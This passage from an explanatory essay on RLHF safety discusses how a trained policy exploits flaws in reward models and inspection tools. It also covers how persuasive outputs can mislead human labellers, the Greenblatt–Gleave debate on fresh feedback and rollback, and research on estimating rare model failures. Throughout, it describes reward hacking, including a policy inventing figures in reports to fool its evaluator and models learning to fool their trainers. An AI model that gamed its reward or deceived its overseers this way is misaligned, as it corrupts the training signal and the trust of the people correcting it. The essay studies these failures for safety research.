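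The objection's force depends on the subject. It has none in Go, where the rules supply the label, and little for a program that a computer can test. It is also weaker early in training. A lone colon fools some model judges but no human reader, so the first rounds mostly turn up mistakes that people can correct safely. As those are fixed, a growing share of what remains also fools people. The danger to the labeller therefore grows as the repair succeeds, and a smooth start is poor evidence that later rounds will be safe.

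#### Several labellers

Extra labellers, like extra evaluators, help mainly with mistakes that they don't share. The inputs that matter most are those that fool nearly everyone. If a report fools 90% of readers, three labellers would all accept it 73% of the time, with no disagreement to reveal the error.

Dividing the work among more people protects the labellers more than it improves the labels. If 100 people shared the 10,000 selected texts, each would face a risk of about 1%, and on average one of them would be harmed. The others could keep working and might notice that a colleague's labels had changed. Having three people label every text would improve the labels but triple the exposure.

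#### Smaller questions

Christiano proposed protecting a human judge by splitting a query into pieces, which could keep any one labeller from reading a whole persuasive report. The answers to the pieces must then combine into the right overall answer, and in Go there is a case where they don't.

A group of stones normally survives if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't save the group. Wu describes a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself and lives even though both its eyes look false by this test. A labeller who saw one eye at a time would apply a sound rule correctly and still judge the group dead. To correct the error, someone has to look at the whole loop, but a persuasive report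 is split up precisely so that nobody judges it as a whole.

#### "I don't know"

Labellers could also be allowed to decline. This removes guesses, but a labeller who has been thoroughly misled doesn't feel that they are guessing. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, the officer marks 700 correctly, is unsure about 250 and is confidently wrong about 50. Letting the officer decline would remove the 250 guesses but not the 50 confident errors.

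Developers then have to decide how to use the officer's "I don't know" answers when training the evaluator. If they discard the reports that got this answer, the evaluator keeps its old marks for them and the search can go on exploiting them. If they give each of these reports a low mark, the evaluator becomes more cautious, but it also learns to reject good reports that are hard to judge. That seems the better choice where a bad approval does much more harm than a missed opportunity, as with a bridge. It still wouldn't protect the officer, who has to read a report before she can say that she doesn't know. A filter could withhold reports very unlike the ordinary ones, but the evaluator would then go untrained on the inputs where it most needs correcting.

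Wei Dai doubts that any adjustment to the loop is enough. He thinks people would need to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to find and fix the adversarial inputs in their own values before extending those values to unfamiliar situations. He doesn't say how to do this. A more limited hope is to need so few labels that a few careful people could supply them without reading thousands of texts chosen to mislead.

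## Would more sample-efficient learning solve the problem?

A more sample-efficient learner needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. If a learner could correct an evaluator from a few hundred labels instead of millions, people could skip most of the reading that puts their judgement at risk. In 2023 the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave argued online about whether an exploitable evaluator causes developers any problem beyond the need for extra labels.

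### Helper models that the main system can exploit

Gleave heads FAR.AI, which had published its position that March. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. A reward model is one kind of helper, and a tool that inspects the main system for hidden goals is another. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine learning system then in use for a non-trivial task. A main system could therefore exploit its helpers, and a safety method that relied on them could fail. FAR.AI gave these subjective ratings:

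| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar aids to human judges | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Groups of copies of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that test or inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

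When the helper supplies the training signal, the system has a strong incentive to find its mistakes, because training rewards any output that fools the helper. Imitation gives a system little reason to look for those mistakes, but it also limits the system to roughly human performance. A tool that only inspects the finished system supplies no training signal, but developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes are still selecting for systems that can fool the inspection.

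FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that this weakness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. By "solved", it meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It was therefore most interested in safety methods that still work when helpers are exploitable. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback was already such a method.

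### Correcting the reward model as the policy changes

Greenblatt's argument depends on people supplying fresh feedback throughout training. When the policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, people give those outputs low ratings, and the next reward model learns from those ratings. The policy may then find another flaw, and people will have to correct that one too. On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit needs more ratings than a robust one, but the method still works.

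Under Greenblatt's scheme, developers would stop before true reward starts to fall, collect new labels, retrain the reward model and continue. The usual penalty for moving far from the original policy would help them stop in time. The reward model only has to be right, on average, about the current policy's outputs and others close to them. He didn't expect it to withstand every attack.

Greenblatt expected that the number of labels would stay manageable, because larger models seemed to need fewer and companies had a commercial reason to reduce the number further. He also mentioned direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this method made the exploitation harder to see but didn't remove it, and later evidence on such methods supports him.

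Greenblatt conceded at the start that the people who give the feedback must themselves withstand whatever the AI shows them. He called this "a pretty different problem" from making AI models robust, which is fair as a reply to FAR.AI. But it is also the problem that Yudkowsky raised, and fresh feedback makes it more pressing, because the loop shows people the outputs that the latest search rates most highly, including those that exploit flaws.

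### How many labels, and how soon?

Gleave came to agree that an exploitable reward model is a sample-efficiency problem when people keep giving feedback. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would probably not be very dangerous. But he warned that the number of extra labels could be enormous, because it might grow exponentially, while the number a robust learner needs would grow linearly.

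Suppose bridge reports can contain any combination of 20 misleading features, such as an invented figure or a flattering reference to the council. If the reward model can learn each feature from one label and recognise it wherever it appears, it needs 20 labels, which would take the officer 20 minutes at a minute each. If it needs a label for every combination, that is 2²⁰ labels, or about a million, which would take nearly nine working years. Real learners fall somewhere between these extremes, and the persistence of circular attacks in Go suggests that some are far from the more efficient one.

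Gleave made a related point about adversarial training. Developers who deliberately search for a model's mistakes still leave many in place, so he saw no reason why the accidental search in ordinary feedback training should do better. This doesn't fully address Greenblatt's argument, which requires the reward model to be reliable only near the current policy. Aouad and colleagues found that gains grow slowly with the number of comparisons, which supports Gleave's point. However, their model assumes that all comparisons are collected before optimisation begins, which Greenblatt wants to avoid.

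They also disagreed about whether human labelling could keep up with training. Gleave imagined developers starting with a harmless model trained on human text and trying to make it much better than people at some task. He expected this to take far more reinforcement learning than bringing out an ability the model already has. He thought people couldn't label outputs fast enough, so the reward model would have to fill the gaps, and the policy would exploit it. Greenblatt agreed that training for so long without fresh labels would probably be hopeless, but thought developers could easily avoid this by collecting labels during training. Gleave expected them to try, but to get too few labels too late.

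Greenblatt also doubted that so much training would be necessary. He argued that a model may already need to be more capable than human writers to predict their writing well, so a modest amount of feedback could bring out abilities beyond theirs. Gleave replied that sample efficiency might vary greatly between tasks, and that people mostly hear about the tasks where feedback training works. When a task needs too many labels, companies would be tempted to train on a cheaper, less reliable signal.

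More labels don't help if people can't tell which output is better. Gleave thought Greenblatt's best reply would be that developers could train a model to copy people's answers where people can judge, and to answer "I don't know" to everything else, including adversarial inputs. A method such as debate would then have to settle the remaining questions. Gleave thought recognising adversarial inputs was a hard problem, though probably easier than answering them all correctly. The proposal would also miss inputs on which people are confidently wrong.

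### Rolling the policy back

Even if people eventually correct a flaw, the policy has by then spent some time being rewarded for exploiting it. Gleave worried that this could strengthen some part of the system that works against its trainers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might teach it to fool the trainers more skilfully. He proposed a way to avoid the risk:

1. Save a copy of the policy.
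2. Train the policy against the current reward model.
3. Have people judge the outputs, and retrain the reward model on their judgements.
4. Discard the newly trained policy, return to the saved copy and train that against the corrected reward model.
5. Repeat until people approve of the result, then save it and move on.

If developers restart the policy at every update, the final policy has never been rewarded for an exploit that people caught. Gleave expected this to take many more labels than the usual method, and suggested using the difference to measure the disadvantage of an exploitable evaluator. Greenblatt asked what benefit the extra labels would bring. He doubted that occasional rewards for exploiting a reward model would change how an AI behaves elsewhere. Gleave accepted that they might or might not, and said he would still worry about exploitable evaluators even with restarts.

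*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports the closest experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave feedback in place of people over four rounds. The most reliable method reset the policy to its starting point each round and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far. Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. In one set of runs, they over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Moving the policy part of the way back to its starting point produced steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

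So exploitation can do lasting harm to a policy, which suggests that rollback is worthwhile. But the experiment gives little support to Gleave's particular fear. The paper attributes the failed recovery to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged training, and nothing suggests that the policies had learned to fool anyone. A drawback of returning to the start is that each round has to repeat the useful training as well as the harmful training.

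Rollback has a more basic limitation when the evaluator is human. Developers can delete a policy that invented figures about steel, but the officer has already read its reports. If each step forward takes three attempts, she reads three batches of reports for every policy the developers keep. Rollback may therefore expose her to more such reports, even though it protects the policy from her mistakes.

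### Low training error, high regret

Greenblatt's claim that a reward model only needs to be accurate near the current policy has a mathematical basis. A reward model can fit its training data well and still lead to high regret, because its average error can be small even when its error on a rare output is large.

Suppose a reward model is trained on 10,000 reports, each with a true value out of 100. 7,000 are ordinary reports worth 60, 2,999 are careful reports worth 80, and one is a report worth 10 because it invents a precise figure. The model rates the ordinary and careful reports correctly but gives the report with the invented figure 95. Its average error is only 85/10,000, or 0.0085 marks. But a policy trained to maximise the rating will learn to invent figures, so it will produce reports worth 10 when it could have produced careful ones worth 80, a regret of 70 marks.

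A low enough average error would rule this out. For the policy to choose reports with invented figures, the model's estimate of the gap between the invented and careful reports must be off by at least 70 marks, so its average error must be at least 0.007 marks. If the error is smaller, the policy chooses careful reports and its regret is zero. But if only one report in a million contained an invented figure, the error would have to be below 0.00007 marks to rule this out.

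Fresh feedback changes the data developers use to measure the error. Once the policy has learned to invent figures, nearly all its reports contain an invented figure, and the model's average error on them is 85 marks, so a few labels are enough to reveal the problem. This is the best argument for Greenblatt's position, but it only works if the officer marks those reports correctly.

Averages can also hide problems among the highest-rated outputs, so *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared the full distributions of proxy and true ratings. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round. Fresh feedback slowed this divergence but didn't stop it.

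### A lower bound on the number of queries

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many queries a learner needs when feedback is unreliable on some cases. A share α of all cases is hard. There are two possible worlds, which agree about the easy cases but disagree about which action is better in the hard ones, and the learner has to work out which world it is in. Labels on easy cases are coin flips. On hard cases they depart from even odds by ε, so with ε = 0.1 they favour one action 60% of the time. Acting on the wrong world's preferences loses an average value of γ. After n queries, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

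(γ/4) × e^(−nακ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

Here κ measures how much each hard case can reveal about which world is real, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Let α be 1%. With ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081, and the exponential factor falls to 1% after about 5,700 queries. With ε = 0.01, so that labels favour one action only 51% of the time, this takes about 576,000 queries. The number grows roughly as 1/(αε²), so reducing ε tenfold requires about a hundred times as many queries.

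These are minimum figures, and a real learner may need more. They also don't settle the argument about exponential growth in the number of queries, because the learner has only one hidden fact to discover. If each of the million combinations of misleading features hid a separate fact, the learner would need separate queries for each one.

The paper's definitions are flawed because they reverse the true preferences and the bias of the labels together. Suppose repairing the bridge is better in one world, and labels favour the better option 60% of the time. In the other world, replacing it is better, but labels favour the better option only 40% of the time. Labels then favour repair 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of queries can distinguish the two worlds. The lower bound on the number of queries is still true, but it is far too optimistic. The query counts above are informative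 only if labels favour the better option more than half the time in both worlds.

On that more favourable reading, a tool that recognises hard cases would help a lot. Gaikwad shows that a simple majority vote on the flagged cases brings the expected loss down to η with about log(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels. With ε = 0.1 and η set to 1% of γ, that is about 230 labels, chosen from roughly 23,000 cases. The paper specifies experiments to test this but reports no results.

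Optimisation can do some of this picking by itself. Gaikwad shows that if the proxy tends to score hard cases higher, stronger optimisation increases their share of what the policy produces. If hard cases score one point more than easy ones, and optimisation multiplies the weight of each case by e^(5 × score), the share of hard cases rises from 1% to about 60%, and the minimum number of queries drops from 5,700 to about 95. Labellers therefore see more of the search's mistakes, as Greenblatt expected, but they also have to judge more of the cases they find hardest.

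With either flagging or optimisation, the officer reads fewer easy cases. If the danger to her judgement comes from the hard cases, reading 230 of them on their own is no safer than reading the same 230 among 23,000 texts. Only a learner that needs fewer hard cases would reduce that danger. At the earlier illustrative risk of one in 10,000 per selected text, labelling 230 texts carries a 2.3% chance of lasting damage, and labelling 20 carries a 0.2% chance.

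### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers might need fewer human judgements if they could estimate how often an evaluator or a policy fails without waiting for failures to occur. Random testing is slow when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles. Its maker would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it meets this standard.

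They instead trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often and so provided more examples. They then used its predictions to choose which situations to test. To get an unbiased estimate, they used importance sampling, which means testing dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and correcting for this afterwards. If a type of case appears in the tests 100 times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

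One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Guided testing typically found a fall within 33 attempts. The median saving was 3,100-fold across the humanoid agents tested and 198-fold for simulated driving. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three was harder, with savings of 34-fold and 14-fold. The method works badly if the final agent fails in ways its predecessors didn't. That is a serious restriction for evaluators under attack, because each round of repair removes the old mistakes and the next search is for new ones.

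Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular question. To do this, they made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them to match the original. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

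Such small probabilities matter when a model answers the same question many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The estimates also depended heavily on wording. One paraphrase raised the same model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to about one in 700, so a low estimate for one question is weak evidence about similar questions.

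Importance sampling still has to find some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied cases where that is difficult, using next-word predictions that small models made on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Measuring the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model. Some methods searched for inputs that would trigger the prediction. Others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to its extremes, without searching for such inputs.

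The search methods did better in that comparison, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where search must fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. A search would have the same difficulty finding a message that damages a reader only when every word is right. Extrapolation could in principle estimate how common such messages are without anyone having to find or read one.

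Wu and Hilton also show that training a model to lower an estimate based on search is essentially adversarial training. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate would be different, and might correct mistakes that no search has found.

Neither approach is dependable yet. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test and found that the search methods often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results using the known true probabilities, which would be unavailable in practice. Their extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs, because it treated related parts of the model's activity as independent.

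Parulekar and Liu tried estimating the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of samples pass the first threshold and a tenth of the survivors pass each of five more, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Their estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from one output to another, and some were far too low because the distribution assumed for extreme activity was wrong. Their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method did better when underestimates counted much more. The older method, which tends to overestimate, may therefore be the better choice when the event could be a catastrophe.

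Errors of this kind can lead to much larger ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted behaviours that had not appeared in testing, and found that moderate underestimates of the extremes led to extreme underestimates of how often the behaviours would occur.

### Learning faster from a damaged evaluator

Every estimator needs a way to decide what counts as a failure. In a driving simulator the failure is a collision, and in Wu and Hilton's tests it is the predicted word, so neither depends on a judgement that could be corrupted. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and name its mistakes as a source of error. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge doesn't detect. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge misses nine out of ten of those, even a perfect estimator will give a rate of one in 100,000.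 A more sample-efficient estimator gives the same wrong figure with fewer samples.

The same applies to labels. If the officer's beliefs about steel lead her to prefer the worse report 60% of the time, a majority vote over 230 labels will pick the worse report with more than 99% probability, by the same calculation that showed 230 labels were enough to identify the better one.

Sample efficiency can still protect her if training finishes before her beliefs change. Say she labels 100 reports a day and comes to believe in the eleven years on day 20. A reward model that needs only 200 labels has them all by day 2, before the damage. One that needs 5,000 doesn't have them all until day 50, and most of its labels come from after the change. However, developers may not use a more efficient learner to reduce the amount she reads. Greenblatt's scheme lets them optimise a little further after each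 batch of labels, so they may instead optimise more strongly with the same amount of reading, and the reports she reads would then be more strongly selected.

If training continues and each model learns mainly from recent labels, the efficient model becomes the worse one. It has learned her new belief by day 22, while the slower model takes until about day 70. An audit on day 30 would show that the slower model was still partly sound and the faster one was already wrong. Keeping the old labels would help in either case. In the four-round experiment, training on all past comparisons worked best even though the labeller never changed. If the labeller can change, the old comparisons also preserve some of her earlier judgement, and a growing conflict between old and new labels would give the town a reason to check her.
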